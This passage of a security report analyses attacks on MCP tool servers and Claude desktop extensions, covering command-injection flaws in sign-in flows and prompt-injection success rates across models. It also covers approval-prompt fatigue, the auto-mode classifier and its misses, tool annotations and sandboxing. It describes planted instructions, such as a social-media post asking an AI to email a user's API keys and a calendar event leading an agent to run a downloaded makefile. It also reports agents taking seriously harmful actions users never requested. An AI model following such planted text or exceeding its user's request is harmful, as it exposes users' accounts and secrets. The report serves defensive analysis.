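| Fixed version | 0.1.16 | 1.18.33 |
| CVE number | CVE-2025-6514 | None |

A common defence is to accept only addresses that begin with `http` or `https`. This would have stopped the mcp-remote attacks that JFrog described, but not the OpenCode attack, which used a valid HTTPS address. OpenCode added the check anyway, but it fixed the flaw by upgrading the `open` package. Someone had reported the package's behaviour on Windows as an injection risk in 2023, and its maintainers had fixed it in version 11, but OpenCode was still using an older version.

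This weakens OX's argument that changing the MCP SDKs would instantly protect every application built on them, which is one of its reasons for wanting the change. An application is protected only when its developers update their copy of the SDK.

Pillar Security reported the OpenCode flaw privately on 29 August 2026, and Anomaly released the fix on 28 September. Anomaly described the change as a reorganisation of the code that opens the browser. It published no security advisory and did not request a CVE number, so automated scanners don't warn people who still use a vulnerable version (1.0.137 to 1.18.32), and these users must check their version themselves.

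Anomaly's security policy puts the MCP servers that a user configures "outside our trust boundary", and the company told Pillar that a malicious server falls outside its threat model. Anthropic had made a similar argument about the calendar attack. That argument is reasonable for a local server, which already runs with the user's rights and doesn't need to attack the client to get them. A remote server doesn't have those rights, and the user has trusted it to provide a service over the web, not to start programs on their computer. An attacker can also take over a legitimate server later, for example when its domain name changes owner.

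Pillar proposed a severity of 9.8. If it used CVSS version 3.1, that score is too high for the same reason as the 9.8 for Cursor. The attack begins only when the developer starts the sign-in. Having the server in OpenCode's settings or opening a session does not trigger it.

In both sign-in flaws, the address goes from the remote server to the client and then to the shell without involving a language model, so training a model to resist hostile instructions does not protect against either flaw. An approval prompt for tool calls would not appear, because signing in is not a tool call.

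### What MCP now requires before a local server starts

MCP's guidance does cover some launches. SEP-1024, a formal proposal from July 2025, addresses "one-click" installation, where a user clicks a button and the host configures a local server. It warns that hosts could run the embedded commands without review or consent, and that users could get used to running anything labelled as an MCP server.

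The proposal is now final. According to Cantina, a client that offers one-click set-up must show the exact command, clearly identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's explicit approval before continuing. The approval prompt for tool calls, by contrast, is not mandatory.

Seeing the whole command helps users catch some attacks. In one example that Cantina reproduces, the command runs a package and then sends the user's login key to an outside address. A dialog that showed only the package's name would hide the theft. But if the harmful code is inside the package, the command may look the same as one for a legitimate server.

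As Cantina describes it, the rule also does not cover the Cursor attack, because an agent editing a settings file is not a one-click installation. A host could cover such edits by following the same three steps for every new or changed entry, whatever its source. Applications such as LangFlow need a different rule, because the person who submits the command may be the attacker, who would approve it.

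Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, in a copy from July 2026, states, "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox." A malicious local server can already run code because the client has started it, so the SDK does not try to defend the client against it. Anyone who wants local servers to run with fewer rights has to enforce that limit themselves.

The policy treats remote connections differently. The project still accepts a flaw in an official SDK as a possible vulnerability if an attacker can reach it through a remote transport, and it asks for reports of injection bugs. The policy does not apply to OpenCode or mcp-remote, but by its standard a sign-in flaw like theirs in an official SDK would deserve a fix.

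The maintainers do not appear to have adopted OX's proposals since April 2026. The July version of the specification does not seem to limit which command a client may start. Anthropic no longer controls the protocol alone. Tom's Hardware reports that it donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The MCP project's *Security Charter* assigns the isolation of stdio processes to the transports working group, so any change to how local servers run would probably start there.

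## How often outside text can reach a powerful tool

Researchers built most of the attacks described so far to show that a route existed. The practical risk depends on how many servers supply the necessary tools, how often a model follows a planted instruction when those tools are present, and whether anyone has used the method on a real victim. Researchers have measured the first two, but mostly for data theft rather than code execution.

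### The share of servers that supply a part

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count. It covers data theft in three steps. One tool brings hostile text into the conversation, another reads private data, and a third sends that data to the attacker. In the paper's example, a user asks for recent social media posts about a conference. One post contains a request for any AI assistant reading it to run a "routine diagnostic", which means reading the user's MCP settings file, with its API keys, and emailing the contents to the attacker.

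The researchers gathered servers from two directories, PulseMCP and MCP Market, and from the GitHub list Awesome MCP Servers. They kept only servers that start with `npx` or `uvx`, commands that fetch and run a Node.js or Python package in one step. That left 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools.

The researchers then used a language model to classify which of the three steps, if any, each tool could perform, based on its description and input schema. Three reviewers checked the classifications. This stage flagged 5,666 tools, or 46 per cent. The researchers then had a real MCP host call each flagged tool and looked in the chat log for evidence, such as a fake secret they had planted. This confirmed 1,062 of the flagged tools.

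| Class | What the tool does | Tools | Servers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| External ingestion | Brings in text an attacker could have written | 487 (4.0%) | 128 (9.4%) |
| Privacy access | Reads local files, messages or other private data | 406 (3.3%) | 155 (11.4%) |
| Network access | Sends text to an outside address | 190 (1.6%) | 96 (7.1%) |
| Any of these | | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |

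Some tools and servers belong to more than one class, and two servers cover all three steps on their own.

The confirmed figures are probably too low. About 30 per cent of the servers needed an account that was hard to obtain, for example because it required a credit card. Others needed a database or a desktop application, and several did not run reliably even when set up correctly. A tool on such a server could fail the practical test but still work for a user who had the account. Zhao and colleagues do not separate these failures from tools that the first stage misjudged, so the true share could be between 8.7 and 46 per cent.

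The ingestion figure applies equally to code execution, because the attacker's text arrives in the same way. The other two classes matter less, because an attacker who wants to run code needs only an ingestion tool and an execution tool. Zhao and colleagues did not count execution tools. They describe an attack that combines a messaging server with a command tool, but leave it for future work. The closest figure in their data is the size of the "Command Execution" category, which contains 71 of the 1,360 servers, or 5.2 per cent. A language model assigned these categories from the servers' descriptions and documentation.

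Their classification also understates what a command tool can do. They classed ten of Desktop Commander's 18 tools as reading private data and none as sending it, even though a program that can run any command can also send a file. They recognised this for a tool called `execute-command`, which they put in all three classes.

### Newer counts

*Parasites in the Toolchain* first appeared in September 2025, and MCP has grown a great deal since. In November 2026, *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) counted 151,497 servers available only as local packages, 332,130 available only remotely and 21,129 available both ways. About 30 per cent of the package names had no published release, so users could not install them from a registry. The study looked for advertising and did not sort the tools by what an attacker could do with them. No newer census appears to repeat Zhao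 and colleagues' classification.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) gives the closest figure for execution tools. It assigns each tool to one group by main function, with 14.8 per cent under web access, 6.1 per cent under file access and 5.0 per cent under terminal execution. The largest group, at 44.4 per cent, is "platform operation", which could include a tool that reads comments on a project board even though strangers can write those comments. The scheme also relies on tool descriptions, so it would miss flaws like the one in Anthropic's Chrome extension.

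The tools people download have become more powerful. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. The share of downloads going to "action" tools, which change something outside the model rather than only read or analyse data, grew from 27 to 65 per cent. Most of this growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a computer or a browser, such as Desktop Commander.

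Action tools also include those that edit a document or send an email, so 65 per cent is far above the share that can run programs. Download counts don't show whether anyone used a tool. But the trend means an instruction hidden in a web page can now do more on a typical set-up than it could in 2024.

### Counting pairs of tools

None of these counts shows which servers people install together, and an attack needs at least two tools in the same conversation. Suppose a user has ten servers. Among all their tools, three can bring in outside text and two can run commands. Hostile text from any of the three could lead to a call to either of the two:

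```
3 ingestion tools × 2 execution tools = 6 pairs
3 ingestion tools × 3 execution tools = 9 pairs
```

Adding one more execution tool raises the number of pairs from six to nine, because the new tool forms a pair with each of the three ingestion tools already installed. The user therefore opens three new routes to the computer after reviewing only one program. Removing every execution tool brings the number of pairs to zero, however many ingestion tools remain.

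By a rough estimate from Zhao and colleagues' figures, ten servers picked at random from their 1,360 would have about a 27 per cent chance of including both a confirmed ingestion tool and a server from the Command Execution category. If the host already has web search, as Claude did in Koi's attack, only the execution tool is missing, and the chance rises to about 42 per cent. Real users don't choose at random, and a programmer is much more likely to have both kinds of tool than someone who only wants help with email.

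Some pairs of tools are more useful to an attacker than others. Zhao and colleagues tested ten chains of three tools, and the one that failed every time combined a web scraper, a work-planning tool and a tool that creates folders in a music collection. They concluded that a model is harder to lead through a series of largely unrelated tools. A calendar and a terminal are also largely unrelated, but a request that calls for the terminal, such as "update this project", is natural in a developer's calendar.

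### How often models follow planted instructions

Zhao and colleagues ran each of the ten chains ten times in Cursor, with its default model and approval prompts switched off. They report that nine chains worked at least once. The attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 trials.

They then ran one chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email, with several models and five host applications. The attack failed in all 75 attempts against GPT-5 and all 75 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. It succeeded in 53 of 75 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45 of 60 against DeepSeek-R1. The host made a large difference for at least one model: the attack succeeded against GPT-4.1 in nine of 15 attempts in OpenAI's Codex, but in only three of 60 in the other four applications. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

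Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, asked whether MCP itself makes attacks easier. They tested 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024 and since replaced. They ran each scenario through MCP servers and, where possible, through equivalent functions that the application called directly.

| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP |
|---|---|---|
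| Instructions in outside content | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Instructions sent through "sampling", which lets a server ask the host's model for text | Not possible | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

According to the abstract, MCP raises attack success rates by 23 to 41 per cent. These figures are percentage points, and the range leaves out the 16.6-point rise for instructions in outside content, the type closest to the calendar and web-page attacks.

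It is also unclear why MCP should have this effect. Applications that call their tools directly usually put all the results into one conversation too, so a hostile result can also influence the next call there. Maloyan and Namiot kept the tools, the hostile text and the prompting the same, but did not test which part of MCP caused the difference. Their study is reasonable evidence that these MCP set-ups were easier to attack than the versions without MCP, but weaker evidence that this will be true of any application using MCP.

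The highest rates come from *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers connected agents to ten real MCP servers, including ones for files, Git, email and cloud computing. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones. It then reworded each malicious request to include a plausible reason for it. The researchers paired each ordinary request with five randomly chosen attacks, giving 500 cases per model in each of two modes.

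| Model | Chooses each step as it goes | Plans all steps first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |

Planning first helped three of the four models, probably because it gave the agent a list of intended steps to follow. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have all released successors to the models tested. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same requests without an attack, so there is no baseline for how often an agent would have taken the harmful step anyway. An agent would presumably almost never delete a database without an attack, but it could more often make milder mistakes that also counted as attacks, such as labelling a task wrongly.

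### The newest models and the software around them

The most recent measurements are from July 2026. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models with 45 attacks in 12 set-ups. Eleven set-ups used an agent framework (ready-made code for building an agent around a model), and the twelfth called the model directly. Of the 9,720 combinations, 9,215 produced a usable result, and the attack succeeded in 2,113 of those, or 22.9 per cent.

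| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic has since released newer versions of its three best performers, and OpenAI has released a successor to GPT-5.5. But newer models aren't always safer. Attacks succeeded twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2.

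In these attacks, the attacker controls an MCP server that the user has installed, whereas the attacker in LayerX's calendar demonstration needed only to send an invitation. Users can easily install a malicious server. Maloyan and Namiot found that 73 per cent of the 127 installation guides they examined told readers to run code straight from GitHub without checking its integrity. Of the 45 attacks, 26 hide their instructions in a tool's description, which a model may treat differently from a calendar event.

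The frameworks offered little protection. They pass tool descriptions and tool results to the model unchecked, and attacks succeeded between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups, including the one without a framework. The rate was lower with the Pydantic AI framework, at 16.6 per cent, because it rejects two tools with the same name, which happened to block some attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain, which makes the most downloaded of the frameworks, replied that its library is supposed to pass on what the server provides and is the wrong place for validation.

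In this study, an attack could count as successful without any data being stolen. The planted secret reached the researchers' own server in 255 cases, or 2.8 per cent of the usable results. In most of the other successful attacks, the model made the harmful call but the tool only recorded it, so no data could leave the computer. This study also had no run without an attack, but Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole experiment, and 93.5 per cent of the individual results were the same.

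Even the lowest rate would matter to an attacker who can send the same message to many people. If 10,000 equally exposed users each encountered one attack with a 0.4 per cent success rate, about 40 would become victims.

### Why the same model gets such different results

No attack succeeded against GPT-5 in Zhao and colleagues' test, but 90.2 per cent did in Zhang and colleagues'. The kind of harm doesn't explain this difference, because attacks also succeeded against GPT-5 in 91 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' data-theft cases.

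The wording of the attacks probably explains much of the difference. Zhao and colleagues used forceful, polite and encoded versions of an instruction to read a file and send it away. The user had asked only for a web page, so the extra steps stood out. Zhang and colleagues gave each malicious request a believable reason and placed it in a long task that already used several tools. Their agents also ran without added defences, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested finished products such as Cursor and Claude Code, whose built-in instructions may have helped them resist. Zhao and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only when the data arrived, while Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they judged success. Neither group tested these explanations.

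Other models show similar gaps. Zhao and colleagues' attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 75 per cent of the time, but Shaikh and Montaruli's only 3.6 per cent. The model may have recognised the later attacks, or it may have struggled to use the tools and so failed to make the harmful calls. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from zero to 14.5 per cent. A success rate therefore depends on the attack and the application as well as the model, so it is risky to quote one as a property of the model alone.

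None of the four studies measured how often a stranger's text leads Claude Desktop to run a command. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) compares seven applications, including Claude Desktop, but it too is about poisoned tools. The effect of approval prompts is also unknown. Zhao and colleagues switched them off, and they cite Anthropic figures showing that about 20 per cent of new users and over 40 per cent of experienced users let an agent run everything without asking for approval.

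### Whether anyone has been attacked this way

A limited search of public reports found demonstrations of attacks through desktop extensions, but no confirmed attack on a real victim. *10K Claude Desktop Users Exposed by Zero-Click Vulnerability* (Underhill, 2026) quotes a warning about the calendar attack that begins "If exploited by a bad actor".

Some sources use "real-world" more loosely. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) list 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems and accept both laboratory tests and attacks in production as evidence. They describe two "real-world incidents". One is the mcp-remote flaw, which a JFrog researcher discovered. In the other, by their account, attackers put malicious files in public GitHub repositories, and an assistant that read them copied data from private repositories. But they list this case as a published security advisory and identify no victim,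 so it is not good evidence of actual harm. The OECD's entry on the calendar attack is not good evidence of actual harm either.

Stein reports that criminals have manipulated AI agents into leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. These cases show that some criminals already find it worthwhile to manipulate agents, but Stein is writing about agents in general, so they don't establish that anyone has used a desktop extension in such an attack.

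The lack of known victims may mean that attacks through extensions are rare. An attacker has to find someone with the right tools and permissions, and ordinary phishing may be easier. But such attacks would also be hard to notice. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the victim gets the requested search results while the theft happens in the background. In the calendar attack, the harmful command can look like ordinary work by Desktop Commander. To trace it, an investigator would need both the conversation and the computer's logs, and would have to find the calendar event that led to the command.

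## Approval prompts, tool labels and the model's own resistance

Approval prompts, tool labels and model training can each stop a harmful call before it reaches an extension. They don't change what the extension can do if the call gets through, because its process still runs with the user's account permissions.

### What a standing permission covers

Claude users can give each connector tool one of four permissions. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains how these combine with the three modes of Cowork, the Claude feature for longer tasks.

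| Permission for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without a check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless an automated check flags the action | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Never runs | Never runs | Never runs |

In Manual mode, the user reviews each request and allows or denies it. Anthropic does not say whether the dialog displays anything else, such as the full command a tool is about to run. It describes only connector tools, so some details in the table may not apply to tools from desktop extensions.

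"Always allow" permits all later calls to a tool, whatever their arguments. Suppose a user asks Claude to run a project's tests. Claude calls Desktop Commander's command tool, and the user sees that the command is harmless and clicks "Always allow". A week later, Claude reads a stranger's calendar event and calls the same tool with a different command. The host passes the call on without asking the user again, as may have happened in LayerX's test.

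The danger of a standing permission depends on how much the tool's arguments can express. A tool that lists calendar events takes little more than a range of dates, which gives an outsider few choices, while a command tool accepts a whole program and so gives an outsider many more.

The "Always ask" setting, which Anthropic is still rolling out, suits a command tool better because Claude should then ask before each use in every mode. But it covers only that tool, and Anthropic warns that Claude may get the same information through another tool without asking. A user who later clicks "Always allow" for the tool, even on a phone, overrides the setting.

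### How people answer repeated prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent. Most commands are harmless, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. The same users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, so they don't agree to everything. A plan in ordinary English is probably easier to judge than a shell command.

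Anthropic also tested attention more directly in an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the decline, but not the low initial rate. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own, so developers with real projects may take more care. But the experiment used commands that were clearly dangerous. Fetching a repository and running its makefile is ordinary for a programmer, so reviewers would presumably catch an attack that works this way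 less often.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows certain shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any command and another 43 per cent allow an interpreter such as Python, which has much the same effect. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks.

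These figures describe programmers. People who use Claude Desktop for email and calendars may behave differently, and they would have less of the knowledge needed to judge a command.

### What a prompt for the calendar attack would have to show

A prompt that displayed only the tool's name and the command `make` would give the user almost nothing to go on. The user needs to know that a calendar event prompted the command, who organised the event, where the code came from and what it could reach. A made-up version might look like this:

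```
Claude wants to run a program on this computer.

Command:      make
Code from:    a GitHub repository downloaded a moment ago
Prompted by:  calendar event "Task Management"
Organiser:    someone outside your contacts
Can access:   everything in your user account

[Don't run]   [Run once]
```

The prompt has no "Always allow" button because the user's answer makes sense only for this event and this repository. It also leaves out the makefile's contents, because few people would read them and the attacker could hide the harmful part in another file.

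The host already has most of this information, but it cannot easily trace the command to a particular piece of text. Asking Claude would be unreliable, because Claude has already read the hostile event and might describe the command as the user's request. The host could still accurately show that Claude had read outside text since the user's last message.

As of March 2026, no MCP client included a tool's risk labels in its approval prompts, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

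### Automated review in place of the user

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a classifier (a language model) decides whether to allow or block a call, instead of the user. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and Team plans in August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

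The system checks both what Claude reads and what it does. A probe scans tool results for text that looks like an attempt to take over the model. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the conversation, but the text still reaches the model. The classifier then reviews the calls Claude makes in two passes. The first is fast and biased towards blocking, and the second uses slower, written reasoning to recheck whatever the first flagged.

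The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not tool results or Claude's explanations. Text in a calendar event therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and Claude's explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic accepts the drawback that when a call contains a value the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the model took it from a tool result or invented it.

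The classifier's default rules would probably have stopped the makefile in the calendar attack, although Anthropic does not report testing this attack. The rules block code cloned from outside repositories, and they treat anything Claude chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. "Take care of it" is a vague request that does not mention downloading a program.

But the protection depends on the product. When a user enters auto mode in Claude Code, it suspends allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, so the commands they cover still go to the classifier. In Cowork, a connector tool set to "Always allow" skips the automated check unless the connector marks it as destructive. If Cowork treats a local command tool the same way, a user who had permanently allowed it would get neither a prompt nor a check unless the tool was marked as destructive.

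In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It caught 800 that the testers had approved and missed six that they had refused. It did less well on a harder set of 52 real cases, assembled by Anthropic, in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. An early version of the classifier missed 17 per cent of these, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. That mistake would matter in the calendar attack too, because the user did ask Claude to act.

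Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate across the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic had never had access to some of these attacks, which makes the improvement more convincing.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, as did 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

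Auto mode is therefore better than approving commands inattentively, as most users seem to do. Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully.

### Labels that servers write for their own tools

Cowork's exception for destructive tools relies on MCP's tool annotations, which have been part of the standard since March 2025. Four of them describe a tool's behaviour, and the standard specifies what a client should assume if a server omits one.

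| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties, so its results may contain untrusted text | True |

Clients should therefore be most cautious with a tool that has no annotations. Many servers omit annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they follow these defaults.

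The server's developer writes the annotations, so a malicious server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it could not trust. The specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol observes that, in practice, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. The requirement then has little effect, because every server in use has been installed by someone.

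The annotations that Anthropic requires for its directory should help with honest but careless developers.

Even accurate annotations would leave out most of what matters in the attacks on desktop extensions. No annotation shows that a tool can run programs, so a tool that deletes calendar entries and a tool that runs shell commands could have the same four values, even though the shell tool endangers the whole computer. An accurate label also would not have revealed the flaw in the Chrome extension's link tool.

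Annotations are also fixed for each tool, so a command tool carries the same warning whether it lists a folder or runs a stranger's makefile. A proposal called SEP-1862 would let the client send the arguments to the server first and get annotations for that particular call, but the server would still write them.

In March 2026, the MCP project had five open proposals for more annotations or closely related features. SEP-1913, which GitHub and OpenAI wrote together, covers trust and data sensitivity. Others would add `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. If tools that read untrusted text were labeled, a host could require stricter approval after one had run, a simple form of tracking where data came from.

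In the same post, the maintainers discuss the combination of a calendar server and a code execution tool. They write that an agent with unrestricted shell access is "one injected instruction away from exfiltration", meaning data theft. They recommend using labels to improve the interface and inform policies, but relying on controls such as sandboxes for guarantees.

### What an administrator can forbid

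Organisations can enforce some restrictions that individual users have to remember to apply themselves. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can set a connector's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for everyone, and Anthropic states that members can't override this. For example, an owner could let Claude read email but not send it.

Cowork also has a setting that controls whether members may permanently allow tools that can change data. It is off by default, and while it is off, Cowork ignores permissions that members saved earlier. Read-only tools are exempt only if the connector labels them as read-only. Anthropic notes that most custom connectors have no labels, so all their tools need approval. A tool that can change data would also be exempt if its connector falsely labeled it as read-only.

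However, blocking permanent approval does not guarantee a prompt. According to Anthropic's table of modes, a tool that needs approval can run in Auto mode without the user seeing anything if the call passes the automated check. An owner who wants people to review such calls also has to turn off Auto mode for the organisation.

Some companies run Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock and configure it with device-management software. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Cowork with third-party platforms* lists the settings available to them.

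| Control | What it can forbid |
|---|---|
| `toolPolicy` | A particular tool on a server the company supplies |
| `disabledBuiltinTools` | A tool built into Claude Desktop, such as web search or the Bash shell |
| `isDesktopExtensionEnabled` | All installation of desktop extensions by users |
| `isDesktopExtensionDirectoryEnabled` | Access to Anthropic's extension directory |
| `isDesktopExtensionSignatureRequired` | Extensions without a trusted publisher's signature |
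| `isLocalDevMcpEnabled` | Local servers that users add themselves |

A signature identifies an extension's publisher. It would not have stopped Koi's attack, which went through extensions that Anthropic itself had written.

Several of these controls can forbid a tool outright, and the extension allowlist can keep a whole extension off the computer, but none of them depends on which other tools are connected. A company can't use them to let Claude read a calendar in one conversation and run commands in another while forbidding both in the same conversation. It can only remove one of the two tools from a computer or a group of people, for example by giving developers only the command tool and sales staff only the calendar. The developers would then also have to give up web search and every other source of outside text, which few would accept.

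Model Context Protocol describes how a policy engine could use annotations to enforce rules about combinations of tools, such as blocking tools that contact outsiders in a session that has accessed private data. It names no client that does this.

### How well current models resist

A July 2026 test measured how well the models themselves resist hostile text. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, which prepared 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios and ran each ten times against several models. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm, such as the theft of sensitive data, financial fraud or phishing for passwords. The agents used MCP tools to control Chrome, so the test resembles Koi's web-page attack more than LayerX's calendar event.

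| Model and set-up | Automated review on | No review or prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% for each | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

If the 0.09 per cent covers the same three Claude models, it is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models themselves therefore stopped nearly all the attacks, and a fall from two successes to none is too small to show that auto mode helped. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence for automated review, because OpenAI's version prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

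Anthropic paid for the test and used it to promote auto mode, but some details of the design make the results more credible. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older Claude model, so if anything they should have worked better against later Claude models than against one from OpenAI. The test also left out the extra protections in each company's browser extension.

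The attackers did not adapt to the models they faced, though. A determined attacker could practise on the current Claude until an attack worked. OpenAI released a new version of its automated review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and both companies have since released newer models.

The zero is also less precise than it looks. If all 720 attempts against one model were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But each scenario ran ten times, and those runs probably tended to end the same way. If they always did, there would be only 72 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 4 per cent.

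### How a small failure rate grows

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Suppose someone asks Claude to review their calendar on each of 250 working days, and an attacker adds a new event to it every day. If each attempt has a probability p of 0.09 per cent of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in the year is 1 − 0.9991^250, or about 20 per cent.

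| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% | 98% |
| 5.83% | 45% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that ignores an event once will probably ignore an identical one later. Repeating one message therefore achieves less than the table suggests. An attacker who rewords the message after each failure could succeed more often. In Sun and colleagues' study, one attack worked only in its eighth version.

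### How far to rely on these defences

The best case for these defences is that they already work with existing extensions and preserve what people installed them for. A developer can still have Claude edit files and run tests across the whole computer. The newest Claude models rarely follow planted instructions in tests, and the classifier catches most of the dangerous commands that people approve. If the two failed independently, the chance of both failing would be about one in 10,000 per attempt, based on the 0.09 per cent from the injection test and the 11 per cent of dangerous commands that the classifier missed in the experiment. Anthropic's staff also accept the remaining risk themselves. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes them as saying that "almost every single person" at the company uses auto mode.

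The estimate of one in 10,000 is probably too low, because the two failures are related. A command that looks ordinary enough for the model to write may also get past the classifier, especially when the user's request is vague. The figures also come from different tests, neither of which used a calendar event to run code through a desktop extension.

Some attacks avoid the approval prompt or take effect before the user answers it, as with mcp-remote, OpenCode and Cursor. In Cowork, a connector tool that the user has permanently allowed can skip the automated check because of a label its developer wrote.

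The strongest objection is the damage a single failure can do. If a harmful call gets past the model and the classifier to a command tool, the attacker gains access to everything in the user's account, just as they would with no defences. Anthropic tells organisations that the risk of prompt injection is "non-zero" despite its training and classifiers. That risk may be acceptable for a tool that can only move meetings, since the user can move them back, but it is much harder to accept for one that can run any program on a computer holding a company's login keys.

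## Isolating the code: Claude Cowork's virtual machine and AgentBound's containers

A sandbox limits what a harmful call can do if neither the model nor the user stops it, but only for processes that run inside the sandbox. Anthropic's Claude Cowork isolates the code that Claude writes but not local MCP servers. AgentBound, a research system built mainly at the University of St. Gallen, isolates the servers.

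### What runs in Cowork's virtual machine

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one and has its own operating system. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes which parts of Cowork use a virtual machine.

| Activity | Where it runs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, web fetches, file access in connected folders | Directly on the computer | Cowork's own permission system |
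| Local MCP servers that come with plugins | Directly on the computer | Cowork's own permission system |
| Shell commands and code that Claude writes | In a Linux virtual machine | The hypervisor, a network filter and limits on system functions |

The hypervisor is the software that separates the virtual machine from the real computer. Cowork uses Apple's hypervisor on macOS and Microsoft's Hyper-V on Windows. A process in the virtual machine cannot open a file on the real computer unless someone has shared it.

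Cowork's permission system gives weaker protection because it is part of the application. It can block calls to a server, but a running server has the user's rights and can open files without going through Cowork. The overview mentions desktop extensions only as something administrators can block. Extensions normally run without a sandbox, and the overview doesn't suggest that Cowork moves them into the virtual machine.

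If the virtual machine cannot start, Cowork's file and web tools keep working, but shell commands fail with the message "workspace unavailable". This is sensible, because running the commands directly on the computer would remove the protection of the virtual machine.

### The calendar attack through Cowork's own shell

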